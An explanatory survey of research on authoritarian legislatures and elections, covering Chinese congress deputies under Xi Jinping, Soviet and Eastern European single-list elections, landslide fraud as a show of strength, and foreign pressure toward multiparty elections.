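Near-unanimous votes can hide disagreements within the government. In *Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature*, Lü, Liu and Li (2020) studied how officials pursue these disagreements through the national congress and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets at the same time but cannot pass laws. They used evidence from education policy between 1983 and 2007.

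*Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes* (Williamson and Magaloni, 2020) summarises how a government agency can promote a policy through the congresses. The agency finds deputies and advisers who will support the policy, and they form a coalition, draft proposals that match the agency's aims, and submit them formally. The proposals show the Party's top leaders how much support the policy has, and sometimes the leaders change course. Deputies have little power of their own in this account, and the leaders still control the outcome.

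Suppose the education ministry wants more money for rural schools and the finance ministry objects. The leaders expect every ministry to ask for more money, so they learn little from another request. Proposals from deputies in many provinces may be more persuasive, although less so if the leaders suspect the ministry organised them.

This makes it harder to tell whom a deputy speaks for. A proposal about rural schools might come from parents in the deputy's province, from the education ministry or from both. Counts of proposals, such as the count of bills sponsored by women, measure how active deputies are but not where their ideas come from.

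### New rules under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping has led the Party since 2012. Tung and Wu (2021), in *What Can Comparative Authoritarianism Tell Us About China Under Xi Jinping*, contrast his rule with the system Deng Xiaoping set up after Mao's death. Under that system the top leader was first among equals, served at most two terms and shared decisions with colleagues who retired at about 68. Xi has broken with it, but unlike Mao he has kept the congress meeting every year and has given deputies more rules to follow.

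The Party now calls its system "whole-process people's democracy", claiming that citizens take part at every stage of government and not only on election day. Zhao points to the 364,000 comments on draft laws that the standing committee received in 2025 through its website and local offices. He says it accepted many of them, but he does not say how many or whether any led to important changes in a draft.

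In March 2025 the congress revised the law on deputies to require them to uphold the Party's leadership and help put whole-process people's democracy into practice. The Diplomat notes that the Party already expected this of deputies, and that the revision made it a legal duty. To help deputies do their job, the revised law also requires state bodies to keep in close contact with them and congresses to organise regular opportunities for them to listen to the public.

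The law also requires congresses to keep a record of each deputy's work and publish some of it. Judging by local rules, the record may include attendance, proposals, training and meetings with constituents. The Party introduced these records mainly to help officials decide whom to renominate. A deputy can fill a record with proposals about road repairs and school meals, but has little reason to risk a complaint that might count against renomination. The law now also lets congresses make ineffective deputies resign.

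These rules apply to people who already have seats. Independent candidates, who run without the Party's backing, can realistically run only at the two lowest levels, where ten voters can jointly nominate someone. Manion found few of them even before Xi's changes. In October 2021, fourteen people in Beijing announced that they would run for their district congresses, but they gave up before the vote, saying that pressure from the authorities had made it unsafe to continue. The vetting committees could have kept them off the ballot, so the authorities seem to have objected to the campaign itself.

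Deputies are also submitting fewer bills. They submitted 269 in March 2025 and 226 in March 2026, the fewest in at least two decades. Deputies use bills to request action by the congress itself, and each bill needs the support of a provincial or other delegation, or of at least 30 deputies. But a deputy acting alone can submit a suggestion, which usually goes to a government department.

*May 2025* (Changhao, 2025) attributes the decline to stricter checks before submission. Government agencies tell deputies which topics are worth raising, and delegations screen drafts for political and legal problems. Changhao infers this from the standing committee's work plans, which since 2025 have openly put quality before quantity. More than half the bills in both years concerned laws that the standing committee already planned to consider.

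Suggestions had been rising for several terms. Changhao thinks they are harder to control because a deputy does not need co-sponsors. The Party may also mind them less because a deputy can write one alone, whereas collecting 30 signatures means organising colleagues. But suggestions also fell in 2026, from 9,160 the year before to the 8,406 reported by Cao (2026) in *8,406 suggestions from national lawmakers forwarded for review*. One year is too short to tell whether the checks now affect them as well. Zhao reports that departments had solved, or scheduled for solution, 75.4 per cent of the issues that deputies raised in 2025, but those departments have an interest in a high figure.

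There is very little evidence that the congress uses AI. Zhao refers to the "intelligent upgrading" of the website that gives deputies information about government work, but he does not explain what the upgrade does or whether it involves AI.

### Whether the older findings still hold

Most evidence on what deputies do predates these changes. Manion's finding probably still holds, because the new rules reward the local problem-solving she described. The limits Truex described on what deputies may say also remain, and the checks on bills have probably tightened them. In Table.Briefings' interview *Changhao Wei* (2025), Wei said that the authorities increasingly choose deputies for political loyalty. If so, fewer deputies may want to test the limits.

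The value of a seat to a company is more doubtful. Truex measured it for 2008 to 2012, before Xi had consolidated his power. The Diplomat's *China’s ‘Two Sessions’* (2023) reports that the annual meetings were losing their appeal for the richest entrepreneurs. Losing a seat can also damage a deputy's reputation, and the standing committee ended the membership of 58 deputies in the year before the March 2026 session.

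Lü and colleagues' evidence is the oldest and comes from a period when several leaders shared power. A ministry that lost an argument with one leader could hope to persuade the others by showing that it had wide support. If Xi decides alone, a ministry gains less from showing wide support and more from convincing him or his aides. But officials still disagree over money and policy, and Xi cannot settle every dispute himself. The new checks may even help these officials, because a proposal that an agency has encouraged is more likely to pass the screening than one a deputy thought of alone.

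## Elections with one candidate in communist states

In a single-list election, each seat has only one candidate or list, approved by the regime. Soviet voters had elections of this kind for half a century, while voters in Chinese townships can choose between candidates vetted by a Party committee. Most explanations of elections in dictatorships rely on competition, which single-list elections lack. Communist governments nevertheless held them every few years and put great effort into them.

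### How a Soviet election worked

In the 1920s, Soviet citizens voted openly and indirectly, and employers, merchants and clergy had no vote. The 1936 constitution promised every adult a direct and secret vote. According to the Wilson Center's *Elections*, the government at first planned to let candidates compete, but backed out when it sensed the danger. Some Orthodox clergy had already tried to field candidates, citing the constitution's promise of religious freedom (encyclopedia article *1937 Soviet Union legislative election*). In the election of 12 December 1937, only two of 1,143 seats were contested, according to *Soviet Polls*, a news report of the time on Papers Past. Mikhail Kalinin, the head of state, said candidates had withdrawn in favour of others out of "social kinship and community of political ideas".

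*A Polish Invention or a Copy of the Soviet Model* (Siedziako 2022) describes how the Party chose each deputy months before the vote. The leadership told local officials how many workers, women and young people it wanted among the deputies, and the officials searched personal files for people who fitted. Workplace meetings then formally nominated the chosen person. If several workplaces in a district held meetings, officials made sure they all nominated the same person. A rally declared this person the only suitable candidate, and the electoral commission registered the nomination.

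Canvassers then visited voters at home, reaching most families at least once before every election. On election day, flags and flowers decorated the polling stations. Voters who supported the candidate dropped their ballots into the box unmarked. Those who opposed him had to cross out his name, and the booth was the place to do it, so anyone who entered it showed the whole room that he might be voting against the candidate. Some voters even wrote their names on their ballots to prove that they had supported the candidate.

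Not voting was dangerous under Stalin. By the early 1980s, according to Time's *Soviet Union*, there was no open punishment, but the police might make a note in the non-voter's file. The state news agency reported a turnout of 99.99 per cent in 1979.

Officials reached such figures partly by cheating. They removed people from the electoral roll, and neighbours, canvassers or members of the electoral commission cast ballots for those who stayed away. If 900 of a precinct's 1,000 eligible voters turned out, officials could strike 80 absentees off the roll and canvassers could cast ballots for another 18. The precinct would then report 918 votes from 920 voters, or 99.8 per cent. Siedziako cites estimates of the true turnout that range from about 75 per cent to between 90 and 95 per cent, which is high even at the lower end for an election that could not change anything.

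### Training activists and forming habits

Up to 15 per cent of the Soviet population eventually helped to run campaigns or polling stations. Each canvasser had a list of people to bring to the polls by a fixed hour, and his superiors could see by the evening whether he had done it. A ruling party that depends on unpaid service from junior members, as Svolik describes, can use elections to test regularly who will do the work. The Party could have organised the same people around harvests or parades instead, but few other campaigns reached every household.

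The state also wanted citizens to learn to take part, and there is some evidence of a lasting effect. *The long-term effects of voting for autocracy* (Northmore-Ball and Tertytchnaya, 2023) combined surveys of more than 40,000 Russians covering national elections from 1991 to 2018. People who had first voted between 1946 and 1966 were more likely to vote in these elections than older or younger generations, including those who came of age during the competitive elections of the 1990s. Northmore-Ball and Tertytchnaya suggest that intensive canvassing over several elections in 1946–66 made voting a habit.

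It is hard to separate the effect of a generation from that of age, because a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Northmore-Ball and Tertytchnaya used several statistical methods to deal with this, but each depends on assumptions. The generation in question also differs from others in more than its first elections, since many of its members grew up during the Second World War. The same people went on voting after the Soviet Union collapsed, so their habit of voting should not be mistaken for loyalty to the regime under which they learned it.

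### A public act of consent

In *Elections without Choice* (1978), edited by Guy Hermet, Richard Rose and Alain Rouquié, the political scientist Juan Linz argued that regimes holding these elections seek unanimity and want every voter to "accept a truth about the value of which there can be no doubt". In the same year, the sociologists Victor Zaslavsky and Robert Brym argued in *The Functions of Elections in the USSR* that the Soviet regime did not need voters to believe in the elections. By taking part, people showed that they had accepted a sham and would not act against it.

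One-candidate elections hid shared discontent, unlike the rally at which Ceauşescu lost control of the crowd. People who privately disliked the regime watched their neighbours drop unmarked ballots into the box and could not tell which of them felt the same. It helped that an unmarked ballot counted as a vote in favour, so only opponents had to do anything unusual.

Consent explains better than the other proposed purposes why officials cared so much about the last few voters. In recollections published by eesti.ca, an Estonian-Canadian website, one Estonian describes voting for the first time on their 18th birthday. The voter spent most of the day at the beach and arrived at six in the evening. The officials were furious, because everyone else on the list had voted and they could have closed at noon, and they threw the gift book for first-time voters at the latecomer.

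Proxy voting is the main problem for this explanation, because someone whose neighbour votes for him has not consented to anything. But he has not publicly refused either, and the regime could tolerate evasion as long as nobody else noticed it.

Rulers may most need a show of consent after a crisis. Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to end its reforms, and the leaders who then took over held an election in 1971. *The Functions of Communist One-Party Elections* describes their elaborate efforts to secure a large turnout that would look like popular endorsement.

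### Choosing and rewarding deputies

A seat was an honour that the Party used to reward model workers. Nomination meetings occasionally had some effect. Gilison (1968), in *Soviet Elections as a Measure of Dissent*, mentions a machine operator in Ivanovo whom a factory meeting turned down because he "didn't share his experience with other workers". The meeting may have followed instructions, but officials could also have learned something from it about a man they knew only from his file.

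This purpose explains the nominations much better than it explains the vote. A Party committee that picked deputies by occupation, age and sex could have appointed them and published their names in a newspaper. At most, the election added to the honour by letting deputies claim the support of an entire district.

### Votes in exchange for repairs

Zaslavsky and Brym also describe voters who threatened not to vote unless the authorities repaired a roof or dealt with a housing complaint. The threat worked because local officials were under pressure to deliver perfect turnout. A family of two voters could not change who won by staying home, but they could spoil the turnout figure, and officials might find it easier to mend the roof than to explain the failure to a superior.

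People could also complain about housing at candidates' meetings, though not about politics. Shops sold scarce goods on election day, such as the sausages and mandarins mentioned in the Estonian recollections.

Voters had limited bargaining power, however. They could ask for something a local official could provide, but a group that withheld its votes over wages or censorship would have been engaging in political opposition. Canvassers could also cast people's ballots for them, which helped those who wanted to avoid the election but made the threat to stay away much weaker.

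### Measuring dissent

When 99 per cent of votes approved the only candidate, Gilison took the other one per cent as a measure of dissent. He estimated that two million negative votes might represent only 500,000 to 700,000 people, because each voter cast as many as seven ballots for different levels of government. Negative votes probably understate opposition, because going into the booth to vote against a candidate took courage. However, some came from people who objected only to a particular candidate.

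Abstention may be a better guide to discontent than the votes cast. *Soviet Elections Revisited* (Karklins 1986) analysed a large sample of recent emigrants and found that non-voters tended to be interested in politics, critical of the regime and involved in dissident activity. They lived mainly in Moscow and Leningrad and had largely grown up after Stalin. Abstention in a free election often indicates indifference, but in Soviet elections it took effort. Emigrants were not typical citizens, though, and the non-voters who stayed may have been less political.

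The official turnout figures hid most of this. Kaasik (2022), in *On the Attitudes of Residents of the Estonian SSR*, reports that official turnout was over 99 per cent in ten consecutive elections to Soviet Estonia's parliament, then fell to 71 per cent in 1990. A leader who relied on these figures would have seen no change for decades and then a sudden drop.

In June 1946, before Poland's communist leaders had full control, they held a referendum to delay a parliamentary election. Soviet security officers helped them forge the published results, while Bolesław Bierut, who headed the provisional parliament, secretly received the real ones. The historian Andrzej Paczkowski later found the real results in the archives.

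| Question | Official share voting yes | Actual share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Senate | 66% | 27% |
| Keep the land reform and nationalised industry | 75% | 42% |
| Secure the new western border | 89% | 67% |

Siedziako writes that the results showed Party leaders where they were least popular, so they could step up propaganda and repression there. Before the election of January 1947, the authorities cancelled the main opposition party's lists in ten districts where it was strongest. Here voting clearly gave a regime useful information, but voters still had an organised opposition to support and were less afraid. By 1952 Poland had the Soviet system, and some officials filled in their reports in pencil, then rubbed out the figures and wrote in better ones.

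### Choice within limits in Poland, Hungary and East Germany

After a wave of protest in 1956, Poland's communists allowed more candidates than seats in each district. For the election of January 1957, people across the country proposed some 60,000 candidates, and the Party let 723 run for 459 seats. It protected its favourites by listing them first. Voters could cross out anyone they disliked, but an unmarked ballot counted for the names at the top. In a district with four seats and six names, for example, the last two could win only if enough voters crossed out people above them.

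Two weeks before the vote, the leadership began to fear losing and urged people to vote without crossing out any names. Władysław Gomułka, the Party's popular new leader, made the appeal himself, and most voters complied. The Party asked people to publicly give up a choice it had just given them, which suggests that it valued a show of consent more than knowing which candidates they preferred.

The results were still informative. Candidates without a party averaged 94 per cent, those of the two small allied parties 91 and 89 per cent, and the communists 88 per cent. One Party activist, Jan Antoniszczak, failed to win half the votes despite his place at the top of the list. Siedziako notes that this never happened again in the elections he studied, which run to 1980.

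Hungary went further with a 1983 law that required at least two candidates in every local district, and in 1985 some independents beat the candidates the authorities favoured. All candidates had to accept the programme of the official front, so voters could not choose between policies.

East Germany allowed several parties but did not let them compete. Christian Democrats, Liberals and two other block parties ran on a joint list with the ruling Socialist Unity Party, and each party's seats were fixed in advance. In the national parliament, each block party had 52 of the 500 seats and the ruling party had 127. The ruling party kept a majority because many deputies from the trade unions and other official organisations were also its members. The block parties gave churchgoers, shopkeepers and farmers a place in the system, which helped the regime co-opt them without competitive elections.

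### How the system ended in 1989

In March 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev let candidates compete for most of the district seats in a new Soviet parliament, the Congress of People's Deputies. Some districts still had only one candidate, who under the old rule needed more than half the votes to win. The rule had not threatened candidates while people were afraid to use the voting booth to cross out a name. But Yuri Solovyov, the Party chief of the Leningrad region, ran unopposed in 1989 and lost because most voters crossed out his name.

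In East Germany, the law allowed citizens to watch the count, and opposition activists did so in many polling stations at the local elections of 7 May 1989. The authorities announced that 98.85 per cent had approved the joint list. In the Berlin district of Weissensee, activists counted more votes against the list than the authorities reported for the whole district, although the activists had not covered every polling station. Even the activists' figures showed that most voters had approved the list, so the government had lied about a vote it would have won anyway. Activists protested against the fraud every month until the regime fell that autumn.

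Poland's communists agreed with the trade union Solidarity to hold a partly free election in June 1989. They reserved 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house for themselves and their allies. Solidarity won all the other seats and 99 of the 100 in a new Senate. Thirty-five leading figures from the ruling camp ran unopposed on a national list, and 33 of them failed to get half the votes because people crossed out their names. The small allied parties, which had obeyed the communists for forty years, then changed sides and gave Solidarity a majority. By late August Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity.

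### Single-list elections today

North Korea still has elections much like the Soviet ones. On 15 March 2026 it elected 687 deputies to its Supreme People's Assembly, with a reported turnout of 99.99 per cent. State media reported that the approved candidates won 99.93 per cent of the vote, not the 99.3 per cent given in the headline of Hindustan Times' *With 99.3% mandate, Supreme Leader Kim Jong Un sweeps North Korea polls* (2026). They also reported that 0.07 per cent voted against, which observers took as an attempt to suggest that voters are free to object.

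The most practical purpose of the vote may be to serve as a census. LatestLY's *Kim Jong-un Wins North Korea Elections 2026 With 99.93% Votes* (2026) reports that neighbourhood units make sure every eligible voter appears. A family would therefore have difficulty hiding that a relative had left the country. The list of deputies also shows who is in favour. More than 70 per cent of them were new, and Choe Ryong-hae, who had chaired the assembly's standing committee, was not among them. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the new assembly amended the constitution that same month to strengthen Kim's authority.

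Laos and Vietnam have more candidates than seats. In 2021 Laos had 224 candidates for 164 seats, and Vietnam had 868 for 500. Both reported turnouts of 98 per cent or more.

Cuba has one candidate per seat but reports much lower turnout. In March 2023 all 470 candidates for the National Assembly won, but official turnout was 76 per cent, down from 86 per cent in 2018. Opposition groups had urged people not to vote. Emigration may explain part of the fall, if people who had left were still on the electoral roll, and a severe economic crisis may have made others indifferent. Still, both Cuba's leaders and their opponents can see from these figures that participation is falling.

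## Landslides and fraud as shows of strength

Soviet officials inflated the figures in elections that only one candidate could win. Rulers who let other parties run often inflate theirs too, even when they would have won without cheating. In 2009 the ruling party's candidate for mayor of the Russian city of Sochi won 77 per cent of the vote in a blatantly unfair election. The New York Times asked why the authorities, if they were going to cheat, did not claim every vote, as in Soviet times, or settle for a less suspicious 55 per cent. *Electoral Fraud* (2009), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, takes up this question.

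One explanation is that dictators use elections to signal strength, which means doing something that takes resources or is hard to fake so that others change their belief about how strong they are. Winning office takes only one vote more than a rival, but a ruler who also wants to deter future rivals may need to win by thirty points.

Simpser (2013), in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, gives the fullest version of this answer. He focuses on manipulation that is both excessive, going far beyond what the ruler needs to win, and blatant, meaning the ruler barely hides it. Simpser argues that such manipulation makes the ruler look strong, which changes how citizens, officials, politicians, unions and businesspeople behave. The ruler then has more freedom in office and faces fewer challenges later.

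Simpser compared elections around the world between 1990 and 2007 and found that excessive and blatant manipulation was widespread, although scholars had usually linked cheating with close races. Many manipulated elections ended in overwhelming victories, and rulers manipulated some whose outcome was hardly in doubt. The elections that were hardly in doubt are better evidence for his argument than the overwhelming victories, because fraud itself helps to produce a large margin. A ruler who announces 80 per cent of the vote may have honestly won 60 per cent and had no need to cheat, or 45 per cent and needed to.

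### Officials and citizens

The main audiences for a landslide are officials and members of the elite, who have to decide whether to stay loyal, and citizens, who have to decide whether to protest. Officials mostly want to know who will be paying them in a few years, while citizens want to know how many others would protest with them.

Gehlbach and Simpser (2015), in *Electoral Manipulation as Bureaucratic Control*, use a formal model to study how rigged elections affect officials. A tax inspector or police chief has little reason to work hard for a ruler who may soon be gone, since the next ruler will not reward him for it. He may work harder if a rigged victory makes him think that the ruler will last. Gehlbach and Simpser find that rigging is more likely when officials depend on the ruler for their careers.

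A large margin makes it harder for citizens to believe that fraud changed the winner. Egorov and Sonin describe a model in which people protest only if the ruler wins narrowly and there is evidence that he cheated. A rigged result of 51 per cent suggests that the other candidate really won, which gives his supporters a clear reason to protest. If the rigged result is 80 per cent, many of them may conclude that their candidate would have lost anyway.

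### Mexico's oversized majorities

In *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), Magaloni argues that Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, wanted far more votes than it needed because the greatest danger came from its own politicians. In 1940, 1946 and 1952, a prominent figure left the party and ran for president against its candidate. A big victory showed others who were thinking of leaving that they would lose.

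Suppose a discontented governor can take 10 per cent of all voters with him if he leaves the ruling party. If the party won the last election by 55 to 45, it would be left with 45 and could lose the presidency, so he can demand a great deal to stay. If it won by 80 to 20, it would still have 70 without him, so he has almost nothing to bargain with.

After 1952 no major figure broke away from the PRI for 35 years, and its official share of the presidential vote was usually above 80 per cent. That share had fallen to 71 per cent by 1982. In the next election Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who had left the party, ran against it, and even the official count gave the PRI barely half the vote. The sequence fits Magaloni's argument, although a debt crisis in the 1980s also gave politicians and voters a reason to leave. Magaloni thinks the PRI won most of its votes through economic growth and public spending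 and used fraud as a supplement. A party that can win landslides this way has less need for fraud. In Indonesia in the 1980s, Suharto's regime similarly came to rely less on blatant fraud and more on patronage.

### Margins that nobody planned

A ruler relies on local officials to commit electoral fraud, and they may cheat more or less than he wants. In *Deliver the Vote!*, Rundlett and Svolik (2016) explain that these officials expect a reward for cheating if the ruler stays in power and risk punishment if he falls. Each therefore cheats only if he expects the ruler to win, and the ruler's chances depend partly on whether the others cheat. When they all expect a victory, nearly all of them cheat, even if the ruler needed help in only a few precincts. When they have doubts, they all hold back, and he may lose an election he could have won with a little fraud.

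Rundlett and Svolik therefore predict more fraud in places where the ruler is already popular. If he wanted fraud only to make up for missing votes, he would order more of it where he is unpopular. Precinct results from Russia's 2011 and 2012 elections give the prediction some support, which Rundlett and Svolik call preliminary.

If they are right, the excessive margins Simpser describes need not be a deliberate message, but could still deter rivals by showing that thousands of officials had bet on the ruler's survival.

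### How a known fraud can persuade

Signalling theory seems to have an obvious flaw. If everybody knows that the result is false, nobody should learn anything from it.

Gehlbach and colleagues answer with a simple model, adapted partly from work by the political scientist Arturas Rozenas. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. He always wins if he is popular, but otherwise he can win only by cheating, which may not work. The opposition can see that he cheated, but not whether he needed to.

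Suppose that 100 such rulers, 60 of them popular, all cheat, and that cheating works for half of the unpopular ones. The 60 popular rulers win, along with 20 of the 40 unpopular ones. Three-quarters of the winners are popular, so after a win the opposition should raise its estimate of the chance that its own ruler is popular from 60 to 75 per cent. If it would rebel only when it thought the chance of his being unpopular was above 30 per cent, it now stays at home. An official who will work hard only for a ruler he thinks is at least 70 per cent likely to be popular starts to do so.

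If 40 of 100 rulers were unpopular and cheating always worked, all 100 would win and the opposition would learn nothing from a victory. It would still think there was a 40 per cent chance that its ruler was unpopular, and it would rebel. Fraud can persuade the opposition only because it sometimes fails, so a landslide is more convincing where officials might have refused to help or voters might have defeated the ruler despite the cheating.

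Simpser has a different reply, which does not depend on how popular people think the ruler is. To rig an election on a large scale, a ruler needs thousands of people who will stuff ballot boxes, alter records and keep quiet, or who will bring whole factories to the polls. Even people who disbelieve the result can see that he has these helpers. A weak ruler would struggle to recruit them, because his officials would fear punishment by the next government.

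In the first reply, the election makes the ruler look popular, and in the second it shows that he can make people obey. Blatant cheating helps with the second but may make him less popular. Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) argue that voters value elections and expect them to be free and fair. If so, open fraud may offend the ruler's own supporters, who had most reason to think he was winning honestly.

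### Obedience without belief

In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen describes how Hafez al-Asad's regime in Syria praised him without trying to be believed. Officials credited him with every talent and called him the country's leading pharmacist. Every referendum on his presidency gave him more than 99 per cent of the vote. Wedeen found that Syrians joked about these claims in private but repeated them in public and acted as if they revered him.

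In one story she heard, a senior officer ordered a group of soldiers to tell him their dreams. One after another, they described glorious visions of the president. One soldier told an insulting dream instead, and the army punished him. The officer had no way to know what the others had dreamed, but he learned that they would say something ridiculous on command, and each of them saw the rest do it.

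Wedeen argues that the claims were useful to the regime because they were absurd. People who praise the president's knowledge of medicines are almost certainly obeying, whereas they might praise a good harvest because they are pleased with it. By the same reasoning, claiming 99 per cent of the vote may serve a ruler better than claiming a believable 65 per cent.

It is hard to tell how much of the obedience came from these performances and how much from the secret police, who would have frightened people anyway. The displays did not remove discontent, and in 2011, after forty years of them, Syrians rose up against Asad's son.

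### When an insecure ruler cheats less

The model implies that the rulers in most danger often aren't the ones who cheat the most. The table uses the earlier assumptions and adds that cheating lowers the ruler's payoff by a tenth of what holding office is worth to him.

| Chance that the ruler is popular, before the vote | The same chance after he cheats and wins | Does the opposition rebel anyway? | Is cheating worthwhile? |
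|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 75% | No | Yes |
| 90% | 95% | No | No |

A ruler in a very weak position would impress nobody with a rigged victory. Rozenas argues in *Office Insecurity and Electoral Manipulation* (2016) that a ruler who fears a coup or a revolt needs a convincing result more than others do and may therefore rig less. His data on elections in dictatorships support this.

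An insecure ruler may still cheat if he can make rebellion dangerous enough. Suppose arrests and shootings deter the opposition from rebelling unless it thinks the ruler is more likely than not to be unpopular. After the first ruler's rigged victory, the opposition puts that chance at only 43 per cent, so it stays at home. Fraud and repression together prevent the rebellion, and a landslide may therefore be a sign of strong police under a weak ruler.

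The third ruler has little reason to cheat because he would almost certainly win anyway. The model therefore explains how known fraud can persuade people, but not why rulers cheat when they are safe, which was Simpser's original puzzle. Explaining that requires something the model leaves out, such as the effect on future rivals or the eagerness of local officials.

### Four recent landslides

In four recent presidential elections, the official result was higher than in the election before.

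| Country and date | Winner | Official share | Share in the previous election | Official turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, July 2024 | Paul Kagame | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98% |
| Russia, March 2024 | Vladimir Putin | 87.3% | 76.7% | 77% |
| Belarus, January 2025 | Alexander Lukashenko | 86.8% | 80.1% | 86% |
| Tanzania, October 2025 | Samia Suluhu Hassan | 97.7% | 84.4%, for her predecessor | 87% |

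A ruler can announce any figure he likes, so these percentages alone cannot show whether he is strong. Which rivals he let run and what people did afterwards are more useful evidence. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Egorov and Sonin in which popular dictators prefer competitive elections, because beating a real opponent proves that they have support. All four governments kept their most serious critics off the ballot, so none of the results is good evidence of popularity, though some may be evidence of control.

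Rwanda's election is the clearest case of control. The authorities barred two well-known critics, Victoire Ingabire and Diane Rwigara, and Kagame's two remaining opponents received less than 1 per cent between them. He has never officially won less than 93 per cent, so nobody can have learned much from the latest figure. As in the Syria Wedeen described, the state got almost everyone to take part in an event whose outcome they already knew, and no significant protest followed. The result cannot show how Kagame would do against an opponent who was free to campaign.

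Putin's result also looks like a show of strength, though a less certain one. Officials delivered it, and no leading politician broke with him over it. Nine months earlier, the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin had marched his troops towards Moscow, which gave officials cause to wonder how secure the president was. The analyst Ivan Shpilkin estimated from irregularities in the precinct results that about 22 million of Putin's 76 million votes were false. Without them Putin would still have had more than 80 per cent, which makes this excessive manipulation in Simpser's sense. Shpilkin's method cannot detect people who voted under pressure from their employers. The electoral commission also refused to register Boris Nadezhdin, who opposed the war in Ukraine. Putin evidently thought that even a modest vote against the war would do more harm than keeping Nadezhdin off the ballot.

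Belarus shows that a landslide does not always deter protest. In August 2020 the authorities gave Lukashenko 80 per cent of the vote against Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, whom he had allowed to run, apparently because he did not take her seriously. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, many of them because they believed she had won. By 2025 his main opponents were in prison or abroad, none of the four candidates who ran against him was a serious challenger, and there were no large protests. His reported share had risen by less than seven points, too little to explain the difference, but four years of arrests can explain it. The 2025 result seems to reflect the strength of a police force, backed by Russia, that had already defeated the opposition.

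Tanzania's result looks the most like a sign of weakness. The authorities had charged Tundu Lissu, the main opposition leader, with treason and excluded his party from the election. They also disqualified the candidate of the next largest opposition party. Protests broke out on polling day, and the government imposed a curfew and cut off the internet. Three days later, the electoral commission announced that Hassan had won 97.7 per cent of the vote. Security forces shot protesters both before and after the announcement. The UN human rights chief said that hundreds of people were believed to have died, and the opposition gave higher figures, which the government disputed. The reported landslide could not have deterred protests that had already begun, and the government still relied on force after announcing it. But the soldiers and police obeyed, so the regime kept the support of the people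 it needed most during the protests.

Hassan may also have had her own party in mind, because she had never led it into an election. Edward Lowassa, a former prime minister, joined the opposition in 2015 after the party passed him over as its candidate, and he won 40 per cent of the vote. Magaloni thinks oversized majorities are meant to prevent such splits. But the party still won that election with 58 per cent, a result that many more Tanzanians could believe.

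## Elections held under foreign pressure

Dictators stage landslide victories mainly for people at home, but many first let other parties run because of pressure from foreign governments. Multiparty elections became common among dictatorships only after 1990. Domestic motives cannot easily explain this timing, because rulers had as much reason to buy off rivals or find out about discontent in 1975 as in 1995.

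### Money, weapons and conditions

In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Levitsky and Way trace the change to the end of the Cold War. Until then, the Soviet Union and the United States both gave money and weapons to friendly dictators and seldom asked for elections in return. Around 1990 much of this support stopped. Many of the governments that lost it were already in economic crisis, and some could no longer pay the officials and soldiers who kept them in power. The remaining donors were nearly all Western, and with the Soviet threat gone they had less reason to tolerate dictators. In 1990 the United States, Britain and France said they would link aid to political reform.

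Rulers also watched what happened to their neighbours. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's former president, explained why it was wise to liberalise early: "When you see your neighbor being shaved, you should wet your beard."

Some rulers miscalculated and lost power. Benin's nearly bankrupt government gave up one-party rule in 1990, and President Mathieu Kérékou lost the election the next year. Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia also lost in 1991. Many others kept control. Levitsky and Way count 33 "competitive authoritarian" regimes in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world. In these electoral autocracies, the opposition can campaign openly and has some chance of winning, but the ruler uses the state to keep it at a serious disadvantage.

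### Kenya, 1990 to 1992

Kenya became a one-party state by law in 1982. In 1990 lawyers, clergy and dismissed politicians began to campaign for the right to form other parties, and in July the police violently broke up a banned rally in Nairobi. President Daniel arap Moi refused to give way for well over a year. In November 1991 Kenya's donors met in Paris and suspended new aid for six months. Within weeks the ruling party accepted competition, and in December parliament repealed the ban on other parties.

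The timing suggests that the donors were the deciding factor, but the protests had helped to turn them against Moi, and without the campaigners there would have been no parties ready to compete.

Moi won Kenya's election of December 1992 with about 36 per cent of the vote, because his three main opponents split most of the rest. His party took 100 of the 188 elected seats. State radio favoured it, and ethnic violence in the Rift Valley had driven many likely opposition voters from their homes. Moi once said that politics "is not like football, deserving a level playing field". Foreign donors resumed aid the following year. He won again in 1997, but a new term limit barred him from running in 2002, and his chosen successor lost.

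### Leverage and linkage

Levitsky and Way distinguish two sources of Western influence. Leverage is a country's dependence on the West, for example on its aid, and linkage is the density of the country's ties to the West. In *International Linkage and Democratization*, they argue that diplomatic pressure and conditions on aid rarely produced democracy by themselves, while linkage did so more consistently.

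Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism* examines all 35 regimes that were or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995. Those with strong ties to the West became democracies, as Mexico and Slovakia did. Where ties were weak, the outcome depended on how well organised the ruling party and the state were. Well-organised regimes such as Tanzania's survived. Poorly organised ones were unstable, but a new autocrat usually replaced the old one. More than a dozen of the 35 had lasted at least fifteen years by 2010.

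Kenya helps to explain why leverage brought elections more often than democracy. Donors could easily see whether Moi had legalised other parties, but judging whether those parties had a fair chance was much harder. *Competitive Authoritarianism* points out that much of the unfairness happens between elections, when the ruling party has most of the money and airtime, and that assessments of the vote often miss it. Mexico's 1994 election was technically clean, but the ruling party admitted to spending thirteen times as much as its two main rivals combined.

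### Why governments that cheat invite observers

Foreign governments that reward elections came to rely on observers to tell honest ones from rigged ones. When the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista tried to invite observers in 1958, the Organization of American States and the United Nations both replied that they lacked the facilities. By 2006 international observers monitored more than 80 per cent of the world's elections. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia both sought reputable observers, and foreign governments and organisations condemned both leaders for fraud.

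Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, asks why a ruler would invite election observers who may expose him. She argues that democratising governments began the practice to win the aid, investment and prestige that went to democracies. Inviting observers set them apart because it was risky for anyone who meant to cheat. Other governments copied them to get the same benefits. Once nearly every government that claimed to be democratic invited observers, outsiders took a refusal as an admission of fraud. In her account, the practice could spread without activists or powerful states campaigning for it.

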